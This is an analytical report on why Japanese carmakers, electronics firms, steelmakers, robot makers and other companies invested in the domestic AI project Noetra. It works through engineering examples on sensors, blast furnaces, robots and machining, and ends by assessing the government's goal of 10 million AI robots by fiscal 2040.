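Honda could use the first reasoning model much sooner in its design offices. It wants to halve the cost, time and work of developing a car from 2025 levels, partly with AI. For completely new cars, the development-time target applies to projects starting in 2028. A language model could check thousands of pages of requirements for contradictions or draft test plans. Honda has not tied this target to Noetra, and a foreign model could do the same work, but a company would rather keep unreleased car designs on its own servers.

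### Toyota and Nissan

Honda is the only carmaker among the 42 participants named in July. Two of the 44 investors are unnamed, so another carmaker could be one of them, but Noetra is very unlikely to have left Toyota off a list of its major participants. Asia Times reported in early July that Noetra was seeking about 40 investors from sectors including the car industry.

Toyota already works with Preferred Networks (PFN), the company that supplies Noetra's head of model development. Toyota's Frontier Research Center and PFN are studying physical AI together. After PFN releases its next AI chips in 2027, they plan to test robots in jobs where the model has to respond very quickly. Toyota also invested about 10 billion yen in PFN in 2017. It can therefore use much of the same expertise without sharing a project with Honda.

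Toyota has other partners for its cars. Fortune (2026) reports that Toyota works on software with Subaru and an American self-driving company. In 2024 Toyota agreed with the telecommunications group NTT to build an AI platform for traffic safety, with a planned investment of 500 billion yen by 2030. NTT is SoftBank's main rival in Japan and isn't on Noetra's list either.

Nissan has chosen the British company Wayve to supply the AI for its next driver-assistance system, which it plans to launch in Japan in fiscal 2027. Nissan is also closing factories and cutting about 20,000 jobs.

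Nissan's finances are a weak explanation for its absence from the list, because some of Noetra's later investors were considering stakes of only tens of millions of yen, though lending good engineers would cost more. More likely, both companies had little to gain from joining. They already have suppliers for their driving software, and NEDO requires Noetra to release its model weights in Japan, so they should be able to try the models without joining. All of this is inferred from what the two companies are doing instead.

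Nissan could still benefit from Honda's work. Honda says the two companies agreed in August that, from fiscal 2029, they will standardise several of the control units in their future cars, along with the operating system and some of the software that runs on them. Adnkronos' *Honda, Nissan to Jointly Develop Core SDV Components* (2026) reports that they will still develop automated driving and driver assistance separately. But if Honda ever got a small driving model based on Noetra's to run on the shared units, Nissan could adopt it with less work than any other carmaker.

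### Sony's image sensors

In July Sony's president, Hiroki Totoki, said Sony would apply the knowledge gained from joint development to entertainment and to semiconductors, which he called critical to physical AI. He emphasised this knowledge more than the finished model. GMT8 Press' *SoftBank, NEC, Honda, and Sony jointly establish a new artificial intelligence company* (2026), a short item based on unnamed sources, had already mentioned semiconductors in April.

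Totoki did not specify which semiconductors he meant, but he probably meant image sensors. Sony makes about half of the world's supply by value. An image sensor is a chip with millions of pixels, each of which turns light into electric charge. Circuits on the chip measure the charge and convert it to a number. Every camera-based robot or car depends on these numbers, and no model can recover a detail that the sensor missed.

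Phone sensors have to produce pictures that people like, whereas a robot needs pictures that its model can use. Suppose a part moves past a camera at half a metre a second. If the sensor collects light for 10 milliseconds, the part moves 5 millimetres and its edges blur. At 1 millisecond, the blur shrinks to half a millimetre, but the sensor collects only a tenth of the light, so the picture gets grainy. The better picture depends on how well the model handles blur and grain. An engineer who knows the model can test this before designing the chip.

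Resolution is a similar problem. A picture of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels, cut into patches of 14 by 14, would give the model about 61,000 tokens to process, so software usually shrinks the picture first, often to something like 224 by 224 pixels, or 256 tokens. If the picture shows a bench one metre wide, each pixel then covers about 4.5 millimetres, up from a quarter of a millimetre, and the pins of a small connector are no longer visible. A sensor could instead send the shrunken picture together with a full-resolution piece showing about 5 centimetres around the gripper. The model would then have to give the sensor the location of that piece, so it helps to design the two together.

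Sony has sold sensors with a built-in AI processor since 2020. The first had about 8 megabytes of memory for its AI program, enough for at most 8 million parameters at 8 bits each. A trillion-parameter model is more than 100,000 times that size, so only a tiny model distilled from Noetra's could run on such a chip. The tiny model might detect movement and activate the larger one.

Sony's commercial reason for joining is probably simpler. More robots need more cameras, and Sony can sell sensors for them whether the robots run on Noetra's model, NVIDIA's or a Chinese one. It has therefore joined Noetra and also plans to join NVIDIA's Cosmos group. If Noetra failed, Sony would still have learned how large models use images.

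Totoki gave no details about entertainment. A model that generates physically plausible scenes would be useful for games and film effects, where small errors in the physics, such as a cup falling slightly too slowly, do much less harm than in a factory. So Sony could probably use an imperfect world model years before a robot maker could.

### NEC's specialised models

NEC has the clearest plan for making money from Noetra. Its president, Takayuki Morita, said the company would build its own specialised models on Noetra's, including models for physical AI, and deploy them. He also cited economic security and the need for more choice among models.

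NEC builds and runs computer systems for companies and governments, and has its own language models, called cotomi. A free base model would save it the most expensive step, the initial training. If Noetra trained a model on 20 trillion tokens and NEC fine-tuned it on 20 billion tokens of a customer's records, the fine-tuning would need about a thousandth as much computing as the initial training. NEC could then charge for preparing the data, testing the model, installing it and keeping it running.

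But the same weights will be available to NEC's competitors. Fujitsu and Hitachi do similar work for many of the same customers, and both are shareholders in Noetra. NEC's advantage would have to come from its own customers' data or from engineers who helped build the base model and know its weaknesses. NEC therefore has a strong reason to lend Noetra good engineers, although PFN's chief executive now leads model development.

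Morita also spoke of turning Japanese know-how and high-quality physical data into value. Much of that data belongs to NEC's customers. A factory that pays NEC to build a private model may not want its recordings used to improve a shared one, so NEC could earn a lot from Noetra's work while giving it little data.

### Mitsubishi Electric's components and data platform

Mitsubishi Electric explained its investment in more detail than the four lead companies did in July. In its notice, the company says that Japanese developers of specialised AI depend heavily on foreign base models. It wants to combine what Noetra learns with its own components and knowledge of many industries, and to offer products that customers can use safely and without interruption. It also plans to link this work more closely with Serendie, its digital platform for combining data from its equipment and services.

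The group makes factory automation equipment, lifts, air conditioners, car parts and power systems, among other things. For physical AI, its motors and the electronics that drive them may matter most, because they can help with the shortage of force data. A motor's torque $\tau$ is roughly proportional to the current $I$ flowing through it:

$$\tau = K_t\, I$$

The constant $K_t$ depends on the motor. Suppose a robot arm pushes a connector on a flexible cable into its socket, and the current in one motor rises by 1 ampere. If $K_t$ is 0.1 newton-metres per ampere and the gears multiply torque by 100, the joint's torque rises by 10 newton-metres, which adds 20 newtons of force at the end of a half-metre arm. When the connector locks, the force and the current drop suddenly. The motor electronics already measure the current, so the robot gets a rough sense of touch without an extra sensor.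 Friction in the gears hides small changes, so detecting a delicate click may still require a sensor in the gripper.

Such records would be easy to store, since readings from six joints, taken 1,000 times a second at four bytes each, come to about 2 gigabytes a day. It would be harder for Mitsubishi Electric to get its customers' permission to use the records, and harder to pair them with video so that a model can learn which event caused each change. The company has not announced that Serendie will collect this kind of data for Noetra, but it is one of the few shareholders that could collect it from equipment already installed in many different factories.

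### How firm the plans are

Less is known about the other electronics makers' intentions. Fujitsu's chief executive spoke in May about the value of domestic models. Fujitsu and Hitachi also plan to join NVIDIA's Cosmos group, according to Evertiq's *Nvidia partners with Japan firms to advance physical AI* (2026), so neither is relying on Noetra alone. The joint release lists Omron, Murata and Sharp but doesn't give their reasons. Omron sells sensors and controllers to factories and could build a model into them. Murata makes electronic components and might want better inspection or handling of tiny parts. Sharp's reason is harder to guess from its products, but it has a business connection with SoftBank, which bought much of its Sakai factory.

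All the July statements about Noetra are much less specific than Honda's agreement with Helm.ai, which covers a particular driving system, specifies what that system will do and where, and gives an approximate start of mass production. Mitsubishi Electric names the platform it wants to connect, and NEC describes a workable business, but Honda and Sony name only broad fields.

This vagueness is reasonable in 2026, since Noetra hasn't released its first model and nobody knows how good it will be. But it means the April report about Honda's self-driving cars described an early intention at best. The firmest commitment so far is in staff. Honda says engineers on loan from the lead companies, other investors and AIST form the core of Noetra's research organisation, and a company seldom lends engineers for long to a project whose results it doesn't expect to use.

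## Why Nippon Steel, Kobe Steel and JFE Steel joined

Nippon Steel, JFE Steel and Kobe Steel, Japan's three blast-furnace steelmakers, all own shares in Noetra, but only Kobe Steel appears to have publicly explained why. JFE already runs its furnaces with purpose-built AI that works well. Noetra's model would be more useful for work this AI doesn't cover, such as interpreting operators' notes and camera images or guiding robots through irregular jobs.

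### Kobe Steel's announcement

Kobe Steel announced its investment on 22 July, six days after Noetra's launch. According to SteelRadar's *Kobe Steel Invests in Japan's Domestic Multimodal AI Project*, the company wants to use sensitive data securely on systems developed and managed in Japan, and expects physical AI to make many of its operations more efficient, especially running equipment and manufacturing plants. SteelRadar mentions no amount, date or particular machine. Kobe Steel's English list of press releases, *Press Releases 2026* (2026), doesn't include the announcement.

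Kobe Steel counts the investment as part of KOBELCO-X, the transformation programme in its business plan for fiscal 2024 to 2026. Kobe Steel's *DX Report 2025* (2025) divides the programme into seven transformations. The two most important are carbon neutrality and stronger profits and growth. Digital technology is meant to speed up all the others, an aim that almost any investment in AI would fit. The plan ends in March 2027, by which time Noetra will have released at most a first language model, so the investment can hardly affect the plan's results.

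Steelmakers understandably want to protect their operating records, which contain their recipes, but running a foreign open-weight model on their own servers would also protect them. SteelRadar describes a model that handles sensor data as well as images, video and sound. A furnace operator would want that, but the kinds of data Noetra has promised for fiscal 2028 don't include sensor readings.

Two smaller projects give a better idea of what Kobe Steel needs. The company wants to inspect its Japanese plants with fewer people. In August it formed a capital and business alliance with Sensyn Robotics, a Tokyo start-up that develops inspection software using AI and drones, according to Kobe Shimbun's *神鋼、ソフト開発新興企業と資本業務提携* (2026). Kobe Steel also tested generative AI on technical documents with help from Kobelco Systems, an IT company (Kobelco Systems, 2026). The software searches the documents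 for relevant passages and gives them to a language model, which bases its answer on them. Both projects can go ahead without a Noetra model, though Kobe Steel could switch them to one later.

### Clues from Nippon Steel and JFE Steel

Noetra's launch release lists Nippon Steel and JFE as participants without a statement from either. Their other work suggests some possible reasons.

Yukinori Iizuka (2026), a senior researcher at JFE, discussed the company's digital strategy in *鉄鋼業におけるデジタル戦略*, a January talk at Chiba University. He said competitors are working on the same methods, so a steelmaker that ignores these methods will lose, though adopting them doesn't guarantee a win. That is a good reason for JFE to join a project that its two domestic rivals have joined. He also called JFE's accumulated knowledge a strength and listed making use of it as a remaining task. Noetra's first model,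 which is meant to be good at Japanese text, could help with that.

Nippon Steel has known Preferred Networks, whose chief executive leads Noetra's model development, for some time. *DXで進化する鉄づくり* (2024), an issue of Nippon Steel's magazine, includes a conversation between the steelmaker's vice president and the head of Preferred Networks at the time. A NEDO project summary describes Nippon Steel's public research project to control equipment at several steelworks from shared data centres. Until now, Nippon Steel has installed a separate control server for each piece of equipment, so every upgrade has to be repeated on each server. The new data centres will contain GPUs, and a large model could run there and serve every site. Nippon Steel may have had this in mind when it invested, but that is a guess.

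### Running a furnace that nobody can see into

A blast furnace is a tall steel tower lined with heat-resistant brick. Machines drop layers of iron ore and coke, a fuel made from coal, into the top, and blowers force very hot air in near the bottom. The coke burns and produces carbon monoxide, which removes the oxygen from the ore. Molten iron collects at the bottom, and workers drain it at about 1,500 degrees. One furnace makes about 10,000 tonnes a day.

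Temperatures inside a blast furnace reach 1,500 to 2,000 degrees, so operators can't look in or measure most of what is happening. They have to work it out from the gas leaving the top, the pressure and temperature at the walls, and the iron that comes out. The ore and coal also vary because they are natural products.

The furnace also responds slowly. Coke takes perhaps six to eight hours to descend, so an operator's shift may end before coke added at the top has any effect. Changes to the hot air work within an hour or two. The effect of powdered coal, which many furnaces burn as a cheaper fuel, is harder to judge. It absorbs heat as it breaks down, so adding more cools the furnace slightly at first and warms it only later, and an operator who reacts to the first reading will add too much.

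If the furnace gets too cold, iron and slag (the molten waste from the ore) can solidify at the bottom and block the outlet. Recovery can take weeks, so cautious operators keep the iron hotter than necessary, which uses more coke and produces more carbon dioxide.

### The AI already at work

JFE's system predicts the temperature of the iron up to 12 hours ahead and controls it automatically. A physical model divides the furnace into small cells and calculates the flow of solids and gas, the chemical reactions and the heat transfer in each. Every 15 minutes, the software repeats the calculation and adjusts the model's uncertain values to fit recent measurements. It combines the physical model with a neural network to predict the temperature, then chooses a correction.

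According to Iizuka, JFE has installed the system on all its blast furnaces and has had no more chilled furnaces. He also reports lower carbon dioxide emissions, but gives no figure for the reduction or for the predictions' average error.

A second system monitors the gas flow. Using less coke makes the flow less stable, and gas sometimes bursts through in one place. Operators couldn't watch all the pressure gauges continuously, and the measure they used before, the pressure difference between heights, didn't reveal the early signs. JFE's software instead uses the fact that the pressures normally rise and fall together. If $x$ lists how far each gauge is from its average and $P$ describes the normal patterns, the software calculates how much of $x$ those patterns leave unexplained:

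$$Q = \lVert x - P P^{\mathsf{T}} x \rVert^2$$

If two gauges that normally move by the same amount both rise by 3 units, $Q$ is 0. If the first rises by 3 and the other falls by 1, the shared movement is 1, which leaves 2 and −2 unexplained, and $Q$ is 8. The first gauge reads the same in both cases, so a simple alarm on it would respond the same way. JFE's system detected signs of trouble three hours in advance.

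JFE also uses small models to check its products. One estimates the surface hardness of steel plate from several magnetic measurements. In two published examples, it estimated Vickers hardness values of 309 and 221, and mechanical tests gave 303 and 221. JFE can now guarantee the hardness of a plate's whole surface, which matters for undersea gas pipelines because hard spots can crack.

Kobe Steel also has AI that supports its furnace operators. The company wrote in a 2025 leaflet that AI quickly learns operating know-how that took people years to acquire, but gave no figures for accuracy or savings.

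### A furnace that starts to cool

A multimodal model could add an explanation to these predictions. Suppose the iron is at its target of 1,500 degrees at 2 a.m., but the physical model predicts it will fall to 1,465 by 10 a.m. An existing control system can add heat, but it can't easily find a cause that is outside its data, and may just adjust one of its uncertain values until its calculations match the measurements.

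Suppose the steelmaker has fine-tuned a Noetra model on its own records. The model receives the prediction, images from cameras at the air nozzles, and the shift log. The images show dark lumps, which are probably unmelted ore. According to the log, there was heavy rain and a load of coke came from an uncovered yard, yet the coke's moisture reading hasn't changed. The same combination appears in an entry from 2019, when the cause was a faulty moisture gauge. The model suggests the gauge is reading one percentage point too low.

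The software can check whether this is enough to explain the cooling. If the furnace uses 350 kilograms of coke per tonne of iron, one percentage point more water means 3.5 kilograms less coke. Heating a tonne of iron and its slag by 10 degrees takes about 12 megajoules, very roughly what a kilogram of coke supplies in the furnace. The missing coke would cool the iron by about 35 degrees, which matches the prediction. If the missing coke had accounted for only 10 degrees, the operator would know to look for another cause.

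The physical model then tests remedies. The hot air contains steam, which absorbs heat as it breaks down, so the software recommends reducing the steam by about 4 grams per cubic metre for the next few hours. It also recommends adding 3.5 kilograms of coke per tonne of iron to the next loads, and restoring the steam when that coke reaches the hot zone. A separate program checks that these settings are within the furnace's limits.

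The operator sees the camera images, the 2019 entry and the forecasts with and without the changes, and can accept, alter or reject the recommendation. She accepts it, and the ordinary controllers make the changes. She also sends a colleague to weigh a sample of the coke before and after drying it, and cancels the extra if the coke turns out to be dry.

A mistake here would cost 1.75 million yen a day, for 35 tonnes of extra coke at an assumed 50,000 yen a tonne. A ten-day stoppage would cost 6 billion yen in lost iron if the iron is worth 60,000 yen a tonne, so even a one-in-a-thousand chance of such a stoppage would justify a day of extra coke.

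### Why furnace operators might not want it

Serious failures are too rare to provide much training data. Suppose a furnace without AI would chill once every five years. A model that checks it every 15 minutes makes about 35,000 checks a year. If 0.1% of those checks produce a false warning, the operators get 175 false warnings for every real failure. They could tolerate that if they only had to add a little extra coke after each warning, but not if they had to slow the furnace down.

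There are so few failures that the developers can't reliably measure how many the model would catch. JFE's success makes this harder because its furnaces no longer produce new examples of failure. The steelmakers could combine their records, much as Kobe Steel and other companies did in the NIMS project on heat-resistant steel. But furnaces differ in size, raw materials and instruments, so a warning sign in one may be normal in another.

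A language model can also give a convincing explanation that is wrong. The rain and the 2019 entry could be a coincidence, and a tired operator at 2 a.m. may trust a convincing explanation more than a number alone. The physical model should therefore check the explanation, and the colleague should still test the coke.

The biggest obstacle for a new model is that the existing ones are good. If JFE no longer has chilled furnaces, a new model can't prevent many more. It could still reduce coke use or help find faults faster, but those gains are smaller, and a steelmaker would have to weigh them against the cost of running and maintaining the model.

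A general model may be more useful where a steelmaker has little past data. JFE plans to build a large electric furnace by 2028 and reduce its blast furnaces from seven to five. Its decades of blast-furnace data will be only partly relevant to the electric furnace. A model trained on broad data about heat, metal and machinery might need fewer examples from the new furnace to become useful. Noetra would have to demonstrate this, and could do so with a fairly small trial.

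### Robots, cranes and fewer workers

Steelworks still have many manual jobs in hot, dusty or dangerous places, including cleaning, inspection, repairs and work beside the furnace outlet. Iizuka said JFE uses existing technology where it is good enough and develops its own for problems specific to steelworks. Irregular jobs and independent movement remain difficult to automate.

JFE has automated one such job, grinding defects off steel pipes. The robot measures the pipe's shape in three dimensions, finds the defect, computes its own path and controls the grinding pressure. Automation cut working time by about 60%. The robot adapts to different pipes without a foundation model, so it is weak evidence that steelmakers need Noetra's.

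Clearing spilled ore from under a conveyor would be a better use for a robot with a general model than working next to a ladle of molten steel, where a 96% success rate would be far too low. Every pile of ore has a different shape and may contain a tool or a cable, which the robot could recognise and work around. If it missed some ore, it could shovel again, so that rate would be acceptable.

A general model would be less useful for controlling a crane's movement. A load on 20 metres of cable swings back and forth once every nine seconds ($T = 2\pi\sqrt{L/g}$), and ordinary software can already time the crane's acceleration to cancel the swing. The model could instead find the right steel coil in a crowded yard or detect a vehicle in the way. A separate safety system would still have to stop the crane if a person walked underneath.

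Kobe Steel could also use such a model in machines it sells. Its group makes construction machinery and welding robots, and has developed remote control for construction machines. Each remote-control session could produce training data, as with Honda's planned remote-controlled robot.

All three companies face a shrinking workforce. Japan's working-age population peaked in 1995 at about 87 million and has fallen below 74 million. At JFE, experienced furnace operators are being replaced by younger ones. Software that searches old logs could preserve some of what the older operators know, but much of their knowledge is unwritten, so the company would have to interview them before they retire.

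If automation keeps furnaces from chilling, new operators won't learn to rescue a chilled one on the job, but they may have to do so if the software fails. JFE could use its physical model as a simulator for practising such emergencies, much as airlines train pilots.

### The emissions condition

Noetra's publicly funded work must lower Japan's carbon dioxide emissions, a condition NEDO detailed in its call for proposals. Steelmakers could do more than most shareholders to help Noetra meet it.

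The standard rules cover an applicant's own emissions and those from the electricity and heat it buys. For emissions up to fiscal 2025, the applicant must set a target for fiscal 2030, have an outside body verify its figures and publish its progress every year. If it misses the target, it must buy approved carbon credits or explain why. From fiscal 2026, it must either join the GX Future League, a government-backed scheme, and report its emissions there, or continue with the earlier measures.

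Small companies, and those that emitted less than 200,000 tonnes in fiscal 2022, can propose other measures instead. Noetra presumably qualifies because it didn't exist in 2022, but its planned computing centre could be responsible for about half a million tonnes a year. A threshold based on past emissions makes little sense for a company about to build one of Japan's largest AI centres.

Another rule, more relevant to steel, requires applicants to set a target for the carbon dioxide that the project itself will save, taking the supply chain into account, and to give METI their measurements when it asks. The call places these duties on Noetra and AIST as the applicants, not on Kobe Steel or the other investors.

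Japan's blast furnaces make roughly 60 million tonnes of iron a year, and a kilogram of coke produces about 3.1 kilograms of carbon dioxide. To offset the computing centre's emissions, the furnaces would have to use about 2.7 kilograms less coke per tonne of iron. By the rough estimate in the furnace example, that means running all of them about 27 degrees cooler on average. JFE's furnaces already have automatic temperature control, so they probably can't save that much more this way. Keeping the gas flow stable with less coke might save more.

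Noetra would also have to show that its model caused the saving, which would require coke and temperature records from before and after a steelmaker started using the model. These records are some of the most sensitive data a steelworks has.

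## Why robot makers, machine-tool builders and other companies joined

FANUC, Yaskawa and Kawasaki Heavy Industries make robots that could run on a Noetra model, but all three are also working with American technology companies. Only FANUC appears to have explained its investment publicly. In its notice of 24 July, FANUC writes that the investment will "further deepen our understanding" of physical AI, including models developed in Japan. The company doesn't promise to use Noetra's model in a robot or to supply engineers or data.

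Robot makers such as FANUC have good reason to follow this technology closely. Besides arms, they sell software, including programming tools, camera software that finds parts, and the controller that keeps the arm on its path. A good general model could take over much of the programming and some of the work of finding parts, but it would be too slow to replace the controller. Such a model could reduce FANUC's software sales somewhat but help it sell arms to factories that can't afford to program them.

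### Other partners in the same week

On 15 July, the day before Noetra's launch, NVIDIA listed all three robot makers among the companies that "intend to join" its Cosmos Coalition, so IDC slightly overstated this by calling it a commitment.

The next day, Fujitsu (2026) announced that it was exploring a shared control platform with the three companies. The platform would connect different makes of robot to business software, so that an order for medicine in a hospital's computer system could send a robot to fetch it. Fujitsu plans to use Cosmos to predict real-world events, and NVIDIA's Isaac and Omniverse software to train and test robots in simulation. Fujitsu calls the platform "sovereign", although much of the technology is American. It owns shares in Noetra but doesn't mention Noetra in the announcement.

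| Robot maker | Project | Main outside technology | Stage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FANUC | Following spoken instructions, collecting parts into kits | Not specified | In use |
| Yaskawa | Fetching objects in an office | SoftBank's vision-language model | Planned demonstration, December 2025 |
| Yaskawa | Putting wire harnesses into a box | SoftBank's development tool, NVIDIA's Cosmos and Omniverse | Trial, July 2026 |
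| Yaskawa | Sorting parts on request | Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | Developed, no release date |
| Kawasaki Heavy | Warehouse work | Dexterity's software and world model | Expanded partnership, June 2026 |
| All three | Shared control platform | Fujitsu's and NVIDIA's software | Under discussion |

FANUC's project is the furthest along. FANUC (2026) reports growing use of the physical AI system it first showed in December 2025, but doesn't give the number of robots or customers.

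### What Yaskawa leaves to the AI

Yaskawa has been the clearest about how it wants to divide the work. It says the AI determines "what needs to be done" and the robot "how to move to achieve it". Yaskawa's *MOTOMAN NEXT AI Robot's Agentic Robot System Powered by Gemini Robotics* (2026) describes a robot that receives a general instruction such as "Please sort these parts". Google's model assesses the scene and works out the steps. The robot's own software then measures each part's position and shape, plans a path around obstacles and checks by touch whether the grip is secure. If the robot drops a part, the system detects this and repeats the task.

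This arrangement suits Yaskawa commercially. The model only has to send a simple objective, such as "pick up this object", so Yaskawa could replace the model without rebuilding the robot. Yaskawa has already used another company's model in a similar role. Under an agreement that SoftBank (2025) announced in December, SoftBank's model set the tasks, using camera images and data from a simulated building management system, and Yaskawa's own VLA model produced the movements. One task was to find a particular smartphone on an office shelf and fetch it.

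Noetra's omni-modal model could do the same job from 2029, but so could whatever Google and SoftBank offer by then. A robot maker that can easily change models has little reason to use a weaker one.

Ordinary path planning works less well for soft objects. A wire harness, the bundle of cables that connects the electrical parts of a car or machine, sags and tangles differently every time. In the July trial, AI recognised the state of the harness and chose where to grip it, while conventional control handled the movements it already did reliably (Yaskawa, 2026). SoftBank supplied the tool for training the AI (SoftBank, 2026). The tool stored recordings from the robot, used Cosmos to generate more data, and tested the trained model in a simulator before engineers put it on the robot.

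Both companies report that the robot handled the harnesses stably, but neither gives a success rate, cycle time or number of attempts. They also say the AI learned in real time, without explaining whether its weights changed during the task or it only processed new images. The trial supports Yaskawa's choice of which jobs to give the AI, but provides little evidence that the system is ready for a production line.

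Kawasaki Heavy has accepted a different division of work for warehouses. The American company Dexterity supplies all the physical AI software, including a world model called Foresight, and Kawasaki contributes its arm technology, according to Evertiq's *Kawasaki Robotics partners with Dexterity to advance warehouse logistics* (2026). If this became normal, robot makers would sell more arms but lose control of the software that directs them. Yaskawa insists that the robot's "body" matters most, which is reasonable as engineering but also protects its business.

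Kawasaki wants a larger role in hospitals. In May it opened a development centre in San Jose, California, to work with NVIDIA, Microsoft, Fujitsu and the chipmaker Analog Devices (Kawasaki Heavy Industries, *Kawasaki Collaborates with NVIDIA, Analog Devices, Microsoft, and Fujitsu*, 2026). Its president, Yasuhiko Hashimoto, said at the opening that the centre would begin with medical and nursing care, developing robots and AI to help patients and staff from arrival at the hospital to care after surgery. He also plans to use the technology in chipmaking and car production, and wants the AI to support people's decisions and actions instead of replacing them (Kawasaki Heavy Industries, 2026).

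### Insurance or a division of labour

The robot makers may have bought stakes in Noetra as an inexpensive way to protect themselves against losing access to American models. They could also be preparing for a lasting division of labour, in which Noetra supplies the general model and each robot maker keeps its own control software.

So far, insurance is the better explanation. Yaskawa does divide the labour this way, but Google and SoftBank have been supplying the general model. On 20 November, Yaskawa's head of AI robotics told Kyodo News that the company would launch a humanoid robot in 2030, or earlier if customers wanted it. Yaskawa plans to work with Fujitsu and NVIDIA to improve humanoids' still limited ability to learn tasks by themselves, according to IT之家's *日本工业机器人制造商安川电机：AI人形机器人将在2030年正式推出* (2026). The article doesn't mention Noetra, even though Noetra hopes to have its model of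 the physical world in fiscal 2030.

A Japanese model wouldn't free Yaskawa from American suppliers, because its MOTOMAN NEXT robots have NVIDIA chips as standard. NEDO also requires Noetra to release the model's weights in Japan, so robot makers don't need shares in Noetra to get the model.

A published trial of a Noetra model on a FANUC or Yaskawa arm would be good evidence for the division of labour. Such a trial will probably not be possible until the omni-modal model, which will accept images, is ready.

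### Machine-tool builders

DMG Mori, Okuma and Yamazaki Mazak build machine tools, which cut metal into precise shapes. None of them appears to have published a reason for investing in Noetra, but two studies suggest possible reasons. A 2024 study commissioned by METI warned that Japanese builders could lose their advantage to whoever controls the digital tools used with their machines. Mizuho Bank's 2025 study found that the builders had few alliances and little contact with each other, which led to a lot of inefficient work. Joining Noetra is an inexpensive response to both problems. Mizuho is also a Noetra shareholder, but it published the study before Noetra existed.

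A general model might help to set cutting conditions, such as how fast the tool turns and how quickly it moves through the metal. For a rotating tool of diameter $D$ in millimetres, a cutting speed of $v$ metres a minute requires

$$n = \frac{1000\,v}{\pi D}$$

turns a minute. A 10-millimetre tool cutting at 100 metres a minute therefore turns about 3,180 times a minute. Faster cutting saves time but wears out the tool. Engineers often estimate the tool's life $T$ with Taylor's formula, in which $m$ and $C$ are constants for a given tool and metal:

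$$v\,T^{m} = C$$

If $m$ is 0.25 and the tool lasts 60 minutes at 100 metres a minute, it lasts 29 minutes at 120. The best speed depends on the price of the tool, the value of the machine's time and the finish the customer wants. Skilled machinists also adjust the speed by listening to the cut.

Specialised AI can already choose such settings. *New Japanese Software Takes On Skilled Work with High Efficiency* (Government of Japan, 2025) describes a program from ARUM, which is not among Noetra's named investors. ARUM trained it on about 5,000 types of tool and more than 10 billion machining conditions, then added theory from materials science and mechanical engineering. Okuma has developed its own machine controllers since 1963 and builds machines that adjust the cutting by themselves, according to its *Corporate Profile* (2024). Noetra's model would have to add something these systems lack,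 perhaps by combining a drawing, the sound of a worn tool and a picture of metal chips wrapping around it.

It could also reduce office work. Industriemagazin's *KI in der CNC-Fertigung* reports that DMG Mori is using AI to cut the time spent programming its machines, and chatbots to make technical information easier to find. Noetra's first language model could power a similar chatbot in Japanese.

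Robots are better suited to the work around the machine. Factories have automated much of the cutting and the movement of parts, but people still watch the machines, clear away chips and decide what to do when something changes. In a project funded by NEDO, a group led by DMG Mori worked on a mobile robot to do some of this work. The robot was meant to travel between old and new machines without any changes to them, analyse their vibrations, check for chips and blow them away. The group planned to use 5G for measurements that needed a quick response and cheaper connections for the rest.

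The robot has to clear away chips because even a thin one can tilt the part. If a chip 0.2 millimetres thick gets under one edge of a part 100 millimetres wide, a hole drilled 50 millimetres deep ends up 0.1 millimetres off at the bottom, which is enough to ruin many precision parts. A general model could help the robot recognise an unusual tangle of chips and try again if the first blast of air didn't remove it.

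### Construction, parcels, power and finance

The release published by Honda lists the builders Kajima and Daiwa House, the parcel group SG Holdings and the power company JERA, but gives no reasons or planned uses. Their businesses suggest some possible ones. Kajima could use Noetra's omni-modal model to monitor safety on building sites, as Shimizu, a construction company not on the list, already does with NVIDIA's software. SG Holdings handles boxes of many sizes, as do the warehouses that Kawasaki and Dexterity want to serve. JERA could use robots to inspect power stations, or a language model to search maintenance records.

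Three banks and three insurers also own shares but did not explain why in the release. They have a lot of confidential Japanese text to process, so they could use Noetra's first model years before robot makers could use the later ones. The banks also lend to manufacturers and could finance their robots.

An insurer has a further reason to want early access to robot data. If 1,000 robots run for a year without injuring anyone, an insurer can be 95% confident only that the injury rate is at most about three per 1,000 robots a year. If the true rate were one per 100,000, a premium based on that upper limit would be 300 times too high. Records from many companies would help an insurer set a realistic price, and cheaper insurance would make it easier for factories to try the robots.

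### Ten million robots by fiscal 2040

The government wants 10 million AI robots working in 18 sectors by fiscal 2040. CNA's *Japan plans sovereign AI model, 10 million AI robots* (2026) reported the target on 1 July, and METI's Satoshi Nohara presented it at the launch event two weeks later. The main argument for it is that Japan is ageing and short of workers. GENIAC's account of Nohara's talk doesn't include a calculation for the target. The target is close to the forecast of 11 million missing workers that some press reports cited in April, but this may be a coincidence, and one robot doesn't necessarily do the work of one person.

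Japan had about 450,000 industrial robots in use at the end of 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics, and installed about 44,500 that year. Most repeat stored paths, so few would count as AI robots. The figure excludes service robots such as cleaning machines and delivery carts.

To reach the target by March 2041, Japan would have to add an average of about 700,000 AI robots a year, even if none wore out. Factories worldwide installed about 540,000 industrial robots in 2024. If Japan started with 45,000 AI robots in fiscal 2027, annual installations would have to grow about 37% every year, reaching roughly 2.7 million in fiscal 2040.

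Prime Minister Takaichi expects 80 trillion yen of public and private investment in physical AI, including semiconductors, by then. Even if all of it were spent on robots, that would be 8 million yen per robot. A factory arm with its gripper, safety equipment and installation can easily cost more than that, so most of the 10 million robots would have to be cheaper machines.

Most of the robots would also have to work outside factories. Japanese manufacturers employ roughly 10 million people, so putting all the robots in factories would mean about one for every worker. Executives at the July event with Fujitsu and NVIDIA hoped robots could help care for elderly people living alone, according to Associated Press' *Fujitsu and leading Japanese robotics companies to use Nvidia technology* (2026). Homes are much harder for robots than fenced factory cells because the objects vary more and a person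 is nearly always within reach.

How hard the target of 10 million is to reach depends heavily on what the government counts as an AI robot. If a cleaning machine that steers itself around a shop counts, the target is ambitious but conceivable. If the robot has to handle unfamiliar objects safely next to people, Japanese companies would have only ten years after Noetra's model, due in fiscal 2030, to turn it into products and install nearly all 10 million robots.
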